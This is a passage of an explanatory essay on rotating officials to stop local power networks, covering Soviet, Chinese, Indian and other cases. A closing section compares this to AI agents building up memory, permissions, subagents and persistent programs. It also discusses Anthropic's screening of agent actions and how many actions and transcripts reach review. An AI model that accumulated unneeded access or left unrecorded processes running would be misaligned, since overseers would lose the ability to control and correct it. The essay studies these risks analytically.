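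In 1962 Khrushchev also split most regional party organisations in two, one for industry and one for agriculture. This halved what many first secretaries controlled without transferring them, and they resented it. The Central Committee removed Khrushchev two years later.

### Did turnover break the circles?

Western scholars agreed that Soviet officials changed posts often but disagreed about why. Merle Fainsod thought that Moscow used rotation to break up family circles, because inspectors too often joined the circles and denunciations achieved little. Alfred Meyer accepted part of this argument but pointed out that many bureaucracies rotate managers they don't suspect of anything, to give candidates for high office wide experience and to see which of them are any good. John Armstrong, who studied careers in Ukraine, also thought that moves were mainly a way to test people before promotion.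 Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington believed that Moscow quietly tolerated family circles because they helped to get supplies where they were needed. They thought rotation stopped officials from becoming too loyal to one branch of the bureaucracy, or from delaying an order until the people who gave it lost interest.

James Oliver noticed that most of these arguments rested on turnover rates, which measure how often a post changes hands but not where the new holder comes from. If the heads of a city's housing and building departments swap jobs, both posts have turned over, but they still know each other and everyone else in the building trade. Oliver classed such a swap as non-disruptive turnover. He counted a move as disruptive only if it took someone to another territory or another branch of the bureaucracy.

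He tested which kind prevailed in Moscow, where American libraries held enough local newspapers to trace careers. He covered the city's party secretaries, party department heads, leading government officers and agency heads from 1950 to 1971. For the years after 1953, he counted people as insiders only if they had served for at least five years in at least two local posts, without a break of five years or more elsewhere. His newspaper records began in 1947, so for the earlier years he used a looser test, based mainly on a person's previous job.

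Khrushchev took over the Moscow region in December 1949 and purged the officials of his predecessor, Popov. Within a year he had replaced all the city party secretaries and 90 per cent of the department heads. Even so, Oliver reports that over 86 per cent of the 97 appointments he counted between 1950 and 1953 went to insiders. His tables, however, list only 79 insiders, or 81 per cent. Excluding the 29 whom Khrushchev at first left in place, the share is about three-quarters, and nearly all the rest are people whose careers Oliver could not trace. Khrushchev broke up Popov's network by removing its leaders, then built his own from the people below them.

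The pattern continued after he left. Of 208 appointments between 1953 and 1971, 78 per cent went to insiders and 4 per cent to known outsiders, with the other 18 per cent unknown. Even some of the outsiders had local ties. Viktor Grishin, who became the city's first secretary in 1967, had run the national trade unions, but he had also worked in the Moscow region and often attended the city committee's meetings. City party secretaries promoted from within had already worked in Moscow for more than nine years on average, although first secretaries held that post for only about three.

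Oliver then classified 40 first secretaries and executive committee chairmen who served between 1965 and 1970 in Moscow, eleven other large cities and the regions around them. Over 82 per cent had spent most of their careers locally. He concluded that frequent turnover had not broken up local networks and might even have helped them, since people who kept changing jobs within one city met more of its officials. He cautioned that people who know each other well may not cooperate. Moscow's construction officials had worked together for two decades and quarrelled so badly that one blamed the feud for delays in building housing.

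Archives opened since 1991 mostly support Oliver's distinction, but they show more outside appointments at the top than his figures suggest. Metelkina traced 159 appointments of first secretaries in the Russian republic between 1953 and 1964. Only 39 per cent came directly from a post in the same region, while 34 per cent came from central bodies and 27 per cent from other regions. Some of the difference comes from method. Metelkina looked at a man's last job and Oliver at his whole career, so they could classify a local man returning from Moscow differently. Oliver's sample also included many lower posts, and his figures for other cities date from after Khrushchev's fall. If both are right, a new first secretary was often a stranger to deputies who had worked together for ten years, much like a Qing magistrate among his clerks.

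The archives also offer evidence about motive. Fedorov's records for 1946–52 best fit Meyer and Armstrong's explanation, since they often mention "weak" secretaries, training courses and a shortage of good candidates. The personal files that might show other motives are still largely closed. Stalin's 1937 speech fits Fainsod's explanation, as does Metelkina's conclusion that Khrushchev's large reshuffles of 1955 and 1961 were partly meant to break ties between regional leaders and patrons in Moscow. Brzezinski and Huntington were probably right that Moscow tolerated circles that delivered results, as it did in Azerbaijan and, for a time, in Riazan. Their claim about narrow loyalties fits the evidence less well, because Oliver found officials who had spent twenty years in the same city's construction industry.

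### Brezhnev's stability of cadres

Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, promised officials "stability of cadres", meaning they could expect to keep their posts. The party abolished the compulsory quotas for renewal in 1966 and increasingly appointed first secretaries from within their own regions. The number of regional first secretaries from the Russian republic who were full members of the Central Committee rose from 36 in 1966 to 60 in 1976, out of 72.

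Central Committee turnover after Khrushchev was closer to the rate in Stalin's last years than to the rate under Khrushchev. Rigby (1983), in *Stalin*, calculated that full members lost their places at an average rate of under 3 per cent a year between 1939 and Stalin's death, 12 per cent between 1956 and 1961, and almost 4 per cent in the fifteen years after 1966. Members were older in this last period, so more of them would have left through death or illness.

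Gorlizki, in *Too much trust*, a study of three regions under Brezhnev, explains the policy as a response to the failure of Khrushchev's reorganisations. Brezhnev relied on long personal relationships because they made the system easier to run. A leader who knew his regional secretaries could settle matters with them without a new rule or another inspection. The secretaries' methods also changed, according to Kokosalakis's (2023) review of *Substate Dictatorship*, an archival history by Gorlizki and Hlevnjuk. Under Stalin, many had ruled by blackmail, by expelling opponents, and by promoting people beyond their merits to make them dependent. By the 1970s, the typical secretary was a "party governor" who relied more on seniority and personal respect.

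This made regional government calmer, but Hlevnjuk thinks it also let local officials become a stable group with close ties to industry, little internal opposition and considerable independence from Moscow.

### The republics

Moscow governed the non-Russian republics with nearly the reverse of the Chinese rule of avoidance. Siegelbaum explains in *Shakeup of the Republic Leaderships* that the first secretary normally belonged to the republic's main nationality. His deputy, usually a Russian or a Ukrainian, controlled appointments and watched him for Moscow. The first secretary had the local ties needed to govern, and the deputy was supposed to keep those ties from becoming dangerous.

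Many of these first secretaries stayed for decades. Sharaf Rashidov led Uzbekistan from 1959 to 1983, Turdakun Usubaliev led Kyrgyzstan from 1961 to 1985, and Dinmukhamed Kunaev led Kazakhstan from 1964 to 1986. They promoted their own people and allowed a large illegal economy, and Moscow accepted this as long as the economy grew and nationalism stayed within limits.

Brezhnev made exceptions in the Caucasus, where corruption had become notorious. In 1969 he put Geidar Aliev, a career KGB officer, in charge of Azerbaijan, and in 1972 he put Eduard Shevardnadze, who had run Georgia's security forces, in charge of Georgia. Both men were natives, but they came from outside the circles they were supposed to break up. Shevardnadze's predecessor had governed for 19 years, and the party removed all his followers and published details of their corruption. In Armenia, Moscow first appointed Russians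 as second secretary and head of the KGB, then in 1974 chose an Armenian educated outside the republic as first secretary. Siegelbaum judges that the informal networks outlasted these changes because the illegal economy still supported them.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, went much further. The party replaced 60 per cent of its regional secretaries between 1985 and 1987. In December 1986 it replaced Kunaev with Gennady Kolbin, a Russian who had never worked in Kazakhstan. Crowds protested in the capital, Alma-Ata, and people died when security forces put down the protests. Kolbin had no ties to Kunaev's network, as Moscow intended, but many Kazakhs saw his appointment as an insult to the republic. In 1989 Moscow replaced him with Nursultan Nazarbayev, a Kazakh who had headed the republic's government under Kunaev. Nazarbayev became president of independent Kazakhstan when the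 Soviet Union collapsed two years later, and he held that office until 2019.

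## Rotation in present-day states and what studies have measured

China's Communist Party copied much of the Soviet system, including the nomenklatura, but by the early 1970s its most entrenched regional leaders were generals. The Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong launched in 1966, had wrecked the party organisation and much of the civil government, and army officers took over their work. Lin Biao, the defence minister, died in 1971 after an alleged plot against Mao. Before his fall, according to a 1973 CIA report, career soldiers headed 20 of the 29 provincial party committees. Men who seemed to be Lin's protégés had run almost all the regional military headquarters.

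Mao reduced the army's role in stages. Time's *The Twenty-Five Years of Chairman Mao* reports that the military's share of the Central Committee fell from 56 to 41 per cent at a party congress in August 1973. On 12 December he proposed to the Politburo that the commanders of the big military regions swap posts, and the order was issued ten days later, according to China Daily's *Dec 12, 1973* (2011). Eight of the eleven regions received new commanders.

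The eight men exchanged posts in pairs. Xu Shiyou, who had commanded the Nanjing region since the mid-1950s, went to Canton, and Canton's commander, Ding Sheng, took over Nanjing. No region was left without a commander, and each new commander had already run a region, so the main difficulty in the handover was learning a new place.

Several commanders had also led the party and the government in a province. Bartke (1975), in *Die militärische Führung unterhalb der Zentralebene seit dem Revirement im Januar 1974*, found a year later that none of them had regained such posts after moving. He also found no commander who had brought subordinates from his old region, as Mirzoyan had done when he moved to Kazakhstan. But he may have missed junior officers who followed their commander, because the government did not announce military appointments and he relied on names in the Chinese press. He still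 considered the commanders the most powerful officials in China, since they controlled the troops.

The exchange separated the generals from their officers, but those officers kept their positions for longer. Dong and Walder, in *Nanjing's “Second Cultural Revolution” of 1974* (2012), show that army officers still dominated civilian government throughout the province after Xu had gone. Civilian officials had to direct a political campaign against them.

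### The party's present rules

The Chinese Communist Party bars officials from certain posts near home, but its ban is much narrower than the Qing one. Under the party's avoidance rules of August 2006, an official may not head the party committee, government, court, police or several other key bodies in the county where he grew up. The same generally applies to his home city. The Qing barred every magistrate from his whole home province and a strip beyond its border. An official from Suzhou can now govern another city in the same province, or serve as a deputy in his own.

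The rules on relatives are closer to the old ones. Spouses, close blood relatives and close in-laws may not supervise each other directly or report to the same leader in one office. They also may not handle personnel, discipline, audits or money in an office that a relative leads. An official whose spouse or child owns a business may not hold a leadership post in the agency that regulates it.

The party also limits how long officials stay. China Daily (2006) reported that officials at county level and above must move elsewhere after ten years in a post, or after ten years at the same rank in one prefecture. They can refuse a transfer only if they are ill, under investigation or within five years of retirement. An earlier version of the party's regulation, which Beijing Review (2007) printed in English, lists several reasons for moving people, including long service in one place, avoidance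 and the need to develop their ability to lead. The Chinese party thus openly gives all of these motives, which Western scholars had debated as explanations for Soviet transfers.

China applies the same reasoning to its own inspectors. He Yong, a senior official in the Communist Party's anti-corruption commission, told China Daily (2008) that people who stay in the same job for a long time "build up too many connections". The Civil Servant Law, as revised in 2018, still has a chapter on exchange and avoidance.

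In practice, local leaders leave long before the ten-year limit. The political scientist Pierre Landry found that the average tenure of Chinese mayors fell from 3.2 years in 1990 to 2.5 in 2001, half of a normal five-year term. The court in the Qianlong reign had a similar problem when it tried and failed to keep good magistrates in place for three years.

### Leaders who move and staff who stay

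Only a small group at the top has these short tenures. The sociologist Zhou Xueguang (2016), in *从“官吏分途”到“层级分流”*, tracked the heads of the main government offices in Yangzhou and Taizhou, two cities in the eastern province of Jiangsu, and in the counties and townships under them. Between 1990 and 2008, about 1 to 5 per cent of these officials moved to another county or city. The rest changed jobs within their own county or city. Oliver, writing about Moscow, called this non-disruptive turnover.

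The people who did move were mostly county and city leaders and the heads of powerful departments, such as the one that handles party appointments. Zhou also followed one township from 2004 to 2014. All sixteen of its leading officials came from elsewhere in the county. One retired there, two deputies had not yet left, and some officials had only recently arrived. The rest had moved to other posts in the county. Most of the locally born staff stayed and expected to stay.

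Zhou attributes this to who makes the appointments. A county party committee chooses the heads of its townships, so it can move them only within the county. To move them further, a higher level would have to collect and judge information about far more people. Zhou could check this explanation against a boundary change in 1996, when Taizhou, until then part of Yangzhou, became a separate city with its own counties. Afterwards, moves between each city and its own counties were usually several times as common as moves between one city and the other's counties, although the distances had not changed.

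As a result, an official can look like an outsider to the people below him, as a magistrate did, and like a local to the people above, as a Qing clerk did. A county department head may have spent thirty years in the county, while the county's party secretary came from elsewhere in the city and will leave soon. The city's department heads may never have worked outside the city. Zhou's records do not show moves from the two cities to other cities or the provincial government, so the true rates are somewhat higher, but he thinks such moves were even rarer. Jiangsu is also one of China's richest provinces and may not be typical. However, national evidence shows a similar pattern. Kostka and Yu (2015), in *Career Backgrounds of Municipal Party Secretaries in China*, examined 898 biographies and found that most city party secretaries had made their careers at city or provincial level, and few had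 risen from a county.

The central leadership has been replacing locals with outsiders at the provincial level. Liang Ziran's *改土歸流與精細培養* (2022) traces the careers of 218 people who headed provincial organisation departments, which manage party appointments, between 1992 and 2021. Natives of the province became steadily rarer in the post. The title borrows the name of an imperial policy of replacing hereditary native chiefs with appointed officials. Liang attributes the change mainly to Beijing's tightening control over the provinces, but also links it to improvements in the party's system for managing officials. An outsider in this post can keep a provincial leader from filling offices with friends, but must choose mostly among people who have spent their lives in the province.

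Russia rotates its governors but has no comparable rule of avoidance. The online journal Russia.Post describes regional leaders as interchangeable with federal officials, and says the Kremlin constantly moves them to guarantee their loyalty. In 2024 the Kremlin sent Yevgeny Pervyshov, a former mayor of Krasnodar, to govern Tambov, several hundred kilometres to the north. In the same round it sent Maria Kostyuk, after only about a year in Moscow, to run the Jewish Autonomous Region in the far east, where she was born and had been the previous governor's chief of staff.

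### Indian officers in their home states

None of this shows whether an official behaves worse at home. Governments choose whom to send where, so any difference between natives and outsiders may only reflect those choices. India offers better evidence because a fixed rule decides where its most senior civil servants work.

The Indian Administrative Service has a few thousand officers who run districts and head government departments. Each officer joins the service of one state, normally for life. Almost all ask for their home state, but only one vacancy in three is open to natives. *Organization of the state* (Xu, Bertrand and Burgess, 2023) used this rule to study 1,471 officers who joined between 1975 and 2005.

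Officers with better examination results are more likely to be posted to their home states, so simply comparing officers posted at home with those posted elsewhere would mislead. Xu and colleagues therefore looked at how the rule sorts candidates. It groups them by year, home state and caste category, and ranks them only within each group. Suppose two candidates from Gujarat belong to the same category and do equally well, but in different years. One is alone in her group and goes home if there is a suitable vacancy. The other has two higher-ranked rivals and probably goes elsewhere. Their postings differ because of how other people did in the examination each year, which should have nothing to do with how good an officer either candidate will be.

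Candidates who were alone in their group were about 23 percentage points more likely to get a home posting. They were similar to other candidates in age, education and earlier work, although the share of women differed. Because being alone did not fully determine who got a home posting, the researchers scaled up the difference in performance between these officers and the others.

To measure performance, Xu and colleagues had 831 senior people rate the officers from 1 to 5 in confidential interviews. The raters, who included other civil servants, politicians, editors, business leaders and heads of charities, gave more than 84,000 scores. Officers in their home states scored 0.28 points (0.27 standard deviations) lower for effectiveness, which is about half the gap between suspended officers and the rest. They also scored lower for honesty, for resisting improper political pressure and for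 helping the poor. The simple comparison had shown no difference in effectiveness, presumably because the officers who went home were stronger candidates, which hid the effect.

Nearly all of the harm occurred in states with more corruption. In the less corrupt states, home officers did as well as outsiders or slightly better. The harm was also greater when more natives of the state had joined in the same year, but only in the more corrupt states. This may be because natives found it easier to do illicit business with one another.

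Ratings measure reputation, and people might judge a home officer more harshly than an outsider for the same conduct. Xu and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared the ratings of suspended home officers with those of suspended outsiders. The suspensions give weaker support. Home officers were more likely to be under suspension around the time of the survey, but over the whole period from 1980 to 2019 the difference appeared only in the more corrupt states. Suspensions are also rare, and politicians sometimes use them against officers with ties to a rival party.

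In the more corrupt states, outsiders did not become as bad as natives over time, even though an outsider who stays in a state for thirty years has plenty of time to befriend its politicians. The gap was widest among the most senior officers. Perhaps friendships made in office do less damage than ties from childhood. But the median officer also changed posts every 14 months, which may have kept outsiders from settling in anywhere. Nobody in the service stayed in one post long enough to separate these explanations.

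### Village high schools

Other Indian research finds that officers with local roots improve public services. *The Indian Administrative Service Meets Big Data* (Vaishnav and Khosla 2016) describes a study by the political scientists Rikhil Bhavnani and Alexander Lee, who compared the share of a district's officers who came from the state with the number of villages that gained a public high school between 1991 and 2001. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of local officers went with a 4.6 per cent increase in the proportion of villages with a high school. The study found no such effect on roads or telephones, for which other bodies were mainly responsible.

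Local officers brought this benefit only in districts where many people could read and newspapers in the local language sold well, and made no difference elsewhere. Knowing the language did not fully explain the benefit, so local officers seem to have had some other advantage, perhaps a better sense of what people wanted or more concern for them.

These findings can both be true. An officer who knows the local landowners can persuade them to give up a plot for a school, and can also find out which of them will pay for a favour. Where newspapers and voters are watching, it is safer for the officer to use that knowledge to get the school built than to collect bribes. In the study by Xu and colleagues, officers serving in their home states also did no harm where the state was less corrupt.

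The studies also cover different people. Bhavnani and Lee studied junior officers working in the districts, whereas Xu and colleagues rated officers with at least eight years of service, many of them heads of departments in the state capital. A junior officer has fewer favours to sell, and his results are easier to see. High schools are also only one kind of result, and an officer could build several while taking bribes and being known for it.

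In China, Persson and Zhuravskaya (2016) found that provincial party secretaries who had risen within their province spent more on education and health and less on construction than secretaries from outside. The researchers thought the insiders were repaying the local elites who had helped them rise. Residents may still have benefited, so it is hard to say whether Beijing should have wanted to break those ties.

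### Bribery in the laboratory

A bribe requires some trust, because neither side can go to court if the other breaks the agreement. In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), the economist Klaus Abbink tested whether rotation destroys this trust. The German government had already recommended rotation for jobs at risk of corruption. One player represented a firm and another an official. The firm could offer the official money, and the official could keep it and then decide whether to grant a permit. Granting it helped the firm but cost the official a little and harmed other participants. Each bribe had a small chance of being discovered, in which case both players lost everything.

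Earlier experiments kept the same two people together for thirty rounds. An official who took a bribe and refused the permit would receive no more offers, so many pairs learned to cooperate. Abbink randomly matched each firm with a new official in every round. Bribes fell by almost half, and harmful decisions caused by bribery fell by about two-thirds.

Some people still paid strangers, and some strangers still returned the favour, so rotation did not eliminate bribery even though the conditions strongly favoured rotation. Each official arrived without knowing what the firm had paid before, and nobody remained in the office to tell him. In Qing China, a firm could ask a clerk what the last magistrate had accepted. The players also had no skills to learn, so changing partners every round did not make them worse at their work. The experiment is good evidence that repeated dealings help bribery,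 but it cannot show how often a real office should change its staff.

### Why a short stay can reward plunder

In Abbink's experiment, rotation left officials as greedy as before but made their partners less trustworthy. Rotation can also change how much an official wants to take. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), using an example from the warlord period after the fall of the Qing. The warlord Feng Yuxiang taxed the people under him heavily, yet many preferred him to the roving bandits he had suppressed. Olson argued that a bandit who moves on has no interest in next year's harvest, while one who stays takes less this year so that there is something left to take later.

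Suppose a village produces a harvest worth 100. An official can take 30 per cent, which the farmers can bear, so the next harvest is as large. Or he can take 60 per cent, which forces them to sell oxen and eat their seed, and the next harvest shrinks to 60 per cent of this one. If he leaves after one year, he does best by taking 60 per cent. If he stays for three years, he has to weigh taking more now against having smaller harvests to take from later.

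| What he does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 30% every year | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Takes 60% every year | 60 | 36 | 21.6 | 117.6 |
| Takes 30% twice, then 60% | 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| Takes 30% once, then 60% twice | 30 | 60 | 36 | 126 |

He does best by restraining himself for one year and plundering for two, which leaves his successor a harvest of 36. With these numbers, an official who knows when he will leave plunders for his last two years, however long his term. That is two-thirds of a three-year posting but only a fifth of a ten-year one. If he doesn't know when he will be ordered to leave, as under the Ottomans, any year may be one of his last two.

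Josephus attributed the same argument to Tiberius, but Olson gives a better reason for the restraint. The governor eases off because he expects to collect from the same people again, so Olson does not need to assume that governors are ever satisfied with what they have taken. However, Olson's bandit has no superior, while an official whose next post depends on his record has some reason to hold back even during a short stay.

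Even officials who don't steal can neglect the future. *Authoritarian Environmentalism Undermined?* (2014), by Sarah Eaton and Genia Kostka, draws on fieldwork in China between 2010 and 2012. Beijing moved local leaders frequently, partly so that they would carry out its orders. Eaton and Kostka found that leaders who expected to leave soon tended to choose quick, low-quality ways of meeting environmental targets. A project that outlasted their stay would take money and effort now, and a successor would get the credit. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and cases, so it is better for explaining how short tenures could cause the problem than for measuring how much of it they cause.

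*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) gives a clearer measure of the harm a change of staff can do. It compares Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. New parties replaced many headteachers and other staff in town-run schools, and pupils' test scores there were then 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Scores did not drop in schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns. These were political replacements, and a planned rotation might have allowed a better handover.

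### Why a transfer can reward honesty

Transferring people can also solve an incentive problem unrelated to corruption or rebellion. Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after a good year, which gave its manager a reason to hold back output. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In *Job Transfers and Incentives in Complex Organizations* (1987), Barry Ickes and Larry Samuelson showed that transfers can stop it.

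Suppose a workshop can make 100 machines a year, but only its manager knows this. The planner has set a target of 80. The manager earns a bonus of 10 for each machine above the target, and each extra machine takes effort she values at 4. If she makes 100 this year, she earns a bonus of 200 for effort worth 80, a net gain of 120. The planner then raises next year's target to 100. Meeting it takes another 80 worth of effort and earns no bonus, so her net gain over two years is only 40. If she makes 80 this year, the target stays at 80 and she can gain 120 by making 100 next year, so she hides what the workshop can do.

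Now suppose she knows she will move to another workshop after one year. Her successor will face the higher target, so she may as well make 100 and collect the 120. Her new workshop may also have a hard target, but that target depends on what the previous manager produced there, so holding back now would not make it easier.

The scheme works only if the manager's secret is about the workshop. If the extra 20 machines come from her own talent, the planner can expect the same of her in every post, so she still has a reason to hide that talent. Transfers also waste what she has learned about the workshop, so Ickes and Samuelson did not recommend them for every job.

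Olson's reasoning favours long stays and theirs favours short ones, because they consider different effects that last from one year to the next. A tax collector who takes too much leaves the village poorer, so he should stay long enough to bear the loss himself. A manager who works hard leaves behind only information about what is possible, and she will reveal it more readily if she moves on before anyone can use it against her. Many posts involve both effects. A Soviet manager who expected to leave could safely reveal what the factory could produce, but could also wear out its machines to produce it.

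### Transfers as rewards and punishments

Officials usually care where they go next, and a government can use this to motivate them. In *Making Moves Matter* (2019), Khan, Khwaja and Olken tested the idea with 525 property tax inspectors in Pakistan. They put some of the inspectors into groups and promised that, at the end of the year, members would choose their next postings in order of performance, starting with the best. Tax revenue grew 30 to 41 per cent faster under the scheme than elsewhere. The gain came before anybody had moved, because the inspectors worked harder for the posting they might get. Judges or governors would be harder to rank this way, because their performance is harder to measure than tax revenue.

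Politicians can use the same power against honest officials. Vaishnav and Khosla describe Ashok Khemka, an officer in the northern state of Haryana who exposed corruption in several departments. The state transferred him 47 times in twenty-four years, or about once every six months. It once moved him from the transport department to archaeology and museums after he made decisions that powerful transport businesses disliked. In a 2010 survey of Indian civil servants, only 24 per cent believed that officers got sought-after postings on merit. Officers who know they can lose a good post at any time are easier to pressure, even if they are never transferred.

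A ruler may also use postings to win elections. Mai Hassan, in *The Strategic Shuffle* (2017), collected about 8,000 appointments of local security officials in Kenya in the 1990s, when President Daniel arap Moi reluctantly allowed other parties to compete. Officers from Moi's own ethnic group tended to go to areas where the vote would be close, and officers from the opposition's groups tended to go elsewhere. In *Regime Threats and State Solutions* (2020), Hassan argues that leaders want officers with local ties where they hope to win people over, because such officers can deal with residents and hand out favours. Leaders prefer officers without local ties where they intend to coerce people, because an officer is less willing to use force against people he lives among. Chinese emperors had worried about the same reluctance when they kept magistrates away from home.

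Hassan's data show where Kenya's president sent officials more clearly than how they behaved once they arrived. But the data are a reason not to assume that every transfer is meant to stop officials from growing powerful, since the president moved them partly to make use of the ties they already had.

The same caution applies to rulers who are famous for constant reshuffles. Haile Selassie, emperor of Ethiopia until 1974, appointed and dismissed people so regularly that the practice had a name, *shum-shir*. Josef Woldense's *The ruler's game of musical chairs* (2018) treats the emperor's government as a network, in which each official who changes jobs links two offices. Unlike a count of dismissals, the network can distinguish reshuffles that scatter officials across the government from those in which a few offices keep exchanging the same people.

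## What AI agents build up in a post

A governor took his memory, friends and ambitions with him when he moved to a new post. But the owner of an AI agent can change the agent's parts separately, so something like a local power base could form in some parts and not in others.

The central part of an AI agent is the model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude, which takes in text and produces text. A model consists of weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and that normally stay fixed while people use it. An instance is one running copy of the model. Every instance has the same weights, but each has its own task and context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier steps it can use at that moment. When a session ends, the context disappears unless the software around the model saves some of it as agent memory, which consists of notes, files and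 records that a later instance can read.

Suppose a furniture company uses an agent to check suppliers' invoices. On Monday, an instance works out that one supplier always sends its credit notes a month late. If the agent has memory, that instance can leave a note for Tuesday's instance, which would otherwise dispute the same bill again. After a year the agent may have a thousand such notes, even though the underlying model hasn't changed.

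Other parties' positions also change during that year. The developer still controls the model and may be able to alter or withdraw it. The employees who used to check the invoices may be forgetting how to do it.

### Knowledge

Agents have only recently been able to gather knowledge in a post. *Memory as Asset* (2026) describes early systems such as AutoGPT as largely stateless. Their behaviour depended only on the current prompt and a limited context, so they could not learn from past tasks or form consistent preferences. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) surveys what developers have added since. Some systems compress the older parts of a long session so that the main points still fit in the context. Others keep records outside the model and search them when needed, or have the agent write down lessons from its mistakes. Some move material between context and storage, as a computer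 moves data between working memory and disk, and others train the model to decide what to keep.

Du lists learned forgetting and trustworthy reflection among the open problems. After three correct bills, an invoice agent might note that a supplier never overcharges, and later instances would then stop checking its bills. Like the old tax registers in a Chinese county office, such notes could keep guiding the work long after they stopped being true.

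The furniture company can read, correct and copy an agent's notes, a large advantage over a Qing magistrate, who could not look inside his clerk's head. Doing so gets harder as the notes multiply, and some memories are not stored as notes. *Learning to Remember* (2026) also covers methods that store memories in a model's internal calculations or weights, where a manager cannot simply read them.

Code that an agent has written is another store of knowledge, and it keeps running whether or not anyone understands it. Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief. The company also reported that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024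 average.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. If people still wrote a tenth of the code, each engineer would be writing about four and a half times as much by hand as in 2024. That is unlikely, so either the human share is far below a tenth or the figures count different things. Either way, people cannot read 45 times as much code as before with the same care. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at the company.

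If reviewers fall behind, asking Claude may be the quickest way to find out what a piece of code does. Magistrates depended in a similar way on the clerk who alone knew who farmed each field, because he kept that knowledge in his memory. But a rival company's model could also read the code files, so Anthropic's engineers may need a capable model more than they need Claude in particular.

### Access

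Unlike a Roman general, an AI agent has no troops, but its access may give it control of money and machines. Its permissions determine what it can read, change or spend, and its credentials are the digital keys that prove it has them.

The invoice agent might start with permission to read one mailbox. It then needs access to the warehouse records to check deliveries, and later the right to pay small bills without a manager's approval. Each request is reasonable, as each extension of a Roman command was. Few people later remove a permission, because removing it might break a task they have forgotten about. Security specialists call this buildup of permissions privilege creep, and they worried about it among human employees long before companies had agents.

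If a company runs many instances of an agent under one account, or lets an agent use an employee's login, its records may not show who did what. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) invited comments on this problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wants to know how organisations should identify and control agents that act with limited human supervision, and it proposes a project to adapt existing access systems to them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

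Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft received over 600 formal responses. This suggests wide concern, but a consultation cannot show how much unneeded access agents have accumulated. The access also belongs to the account, not the model, so an agent does not take it to its next post the way an Ottoman governor took his household.

### Subordinates

An agent with a large job can create its own staff by starting other agents, giving each a task and combining their results. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes agents delegating dozens of tasks in this way.

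Unlike the men Mirzoyan brought to Kazakhstan, these subordinates have no salaries or careers to lose if the agent that started them is replaced, and most of them stop running when the task is finished. But an agent can leave behind other things that keep working, such as a program it set to run every night. If nobody recorded why the program exists, the company may be afraid to turn it off.

The number of agents also affects how closely people can watch them. In August 2026, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. It made more than a billion of these decisions that month, so it blocked over 21,000 actions. A second system flags about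 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The low rate of blocking could mean that agents rarely attempt anything dangerous or that the screening misses a good deal.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely without people.

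The estimate rests on about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic drew from its internal records for July and sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. The result has obvious weaknesses as a measure of dependence. AI models judged how important AI was, and a person may be able to take back a task that Claude leads right away, with no worse result than a slower week.

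Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help competitors. Here the developer, not Claude, holds the kind of private knowledge that made officials hard to govern.

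### The protests over GPT-4o

On 6 and 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o was more a conversational model than an agent, but its removal is the best-documented case of people trying to keep a model in its post. Thousands protested within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option.

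Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers coded what each post expressed. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, about 13 per cent described relying on it for work, and about 6 per cent did both.

Some of the model's allies, like an official's, were also people who would lose by its removal. One user begged OpenAI to save a friend, as an ally would. Another, who had used GPT-4o as a "partner" in a creative business, called its sudden loss a huge blow, which is closer to a contractor's complaint about losing his patron. Such users had learned the model's quirks and arranged their work around them, and the new model made that effort worthless.

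The percentages describe protesters rather than users in general, because the posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had used the campaign's hashtag. People may also exaggerate their grief in public. Lai also found that many objected to losing their choice of model, so some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. A company that had given notice might have faced a smaller protest.

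Other research shows that the reaction extended beyond English speakers and lasted more than a week. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese and English comments. It quotes people in both languages who felt they had lost a companion, and others who found GPT-5 worse at reasoning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts a much larger collection of roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15 per cent concerned people's own experiences with GPT-4o. More than a fifth dealt with collective action or with users' rights and AI governance, so the movement had become partly political.

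Early in 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day, although with ChatGPT's user numbers that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. By then most users had spent six months with the newer models, which suggests that people who depend on a model can get used to its successor if they have time.

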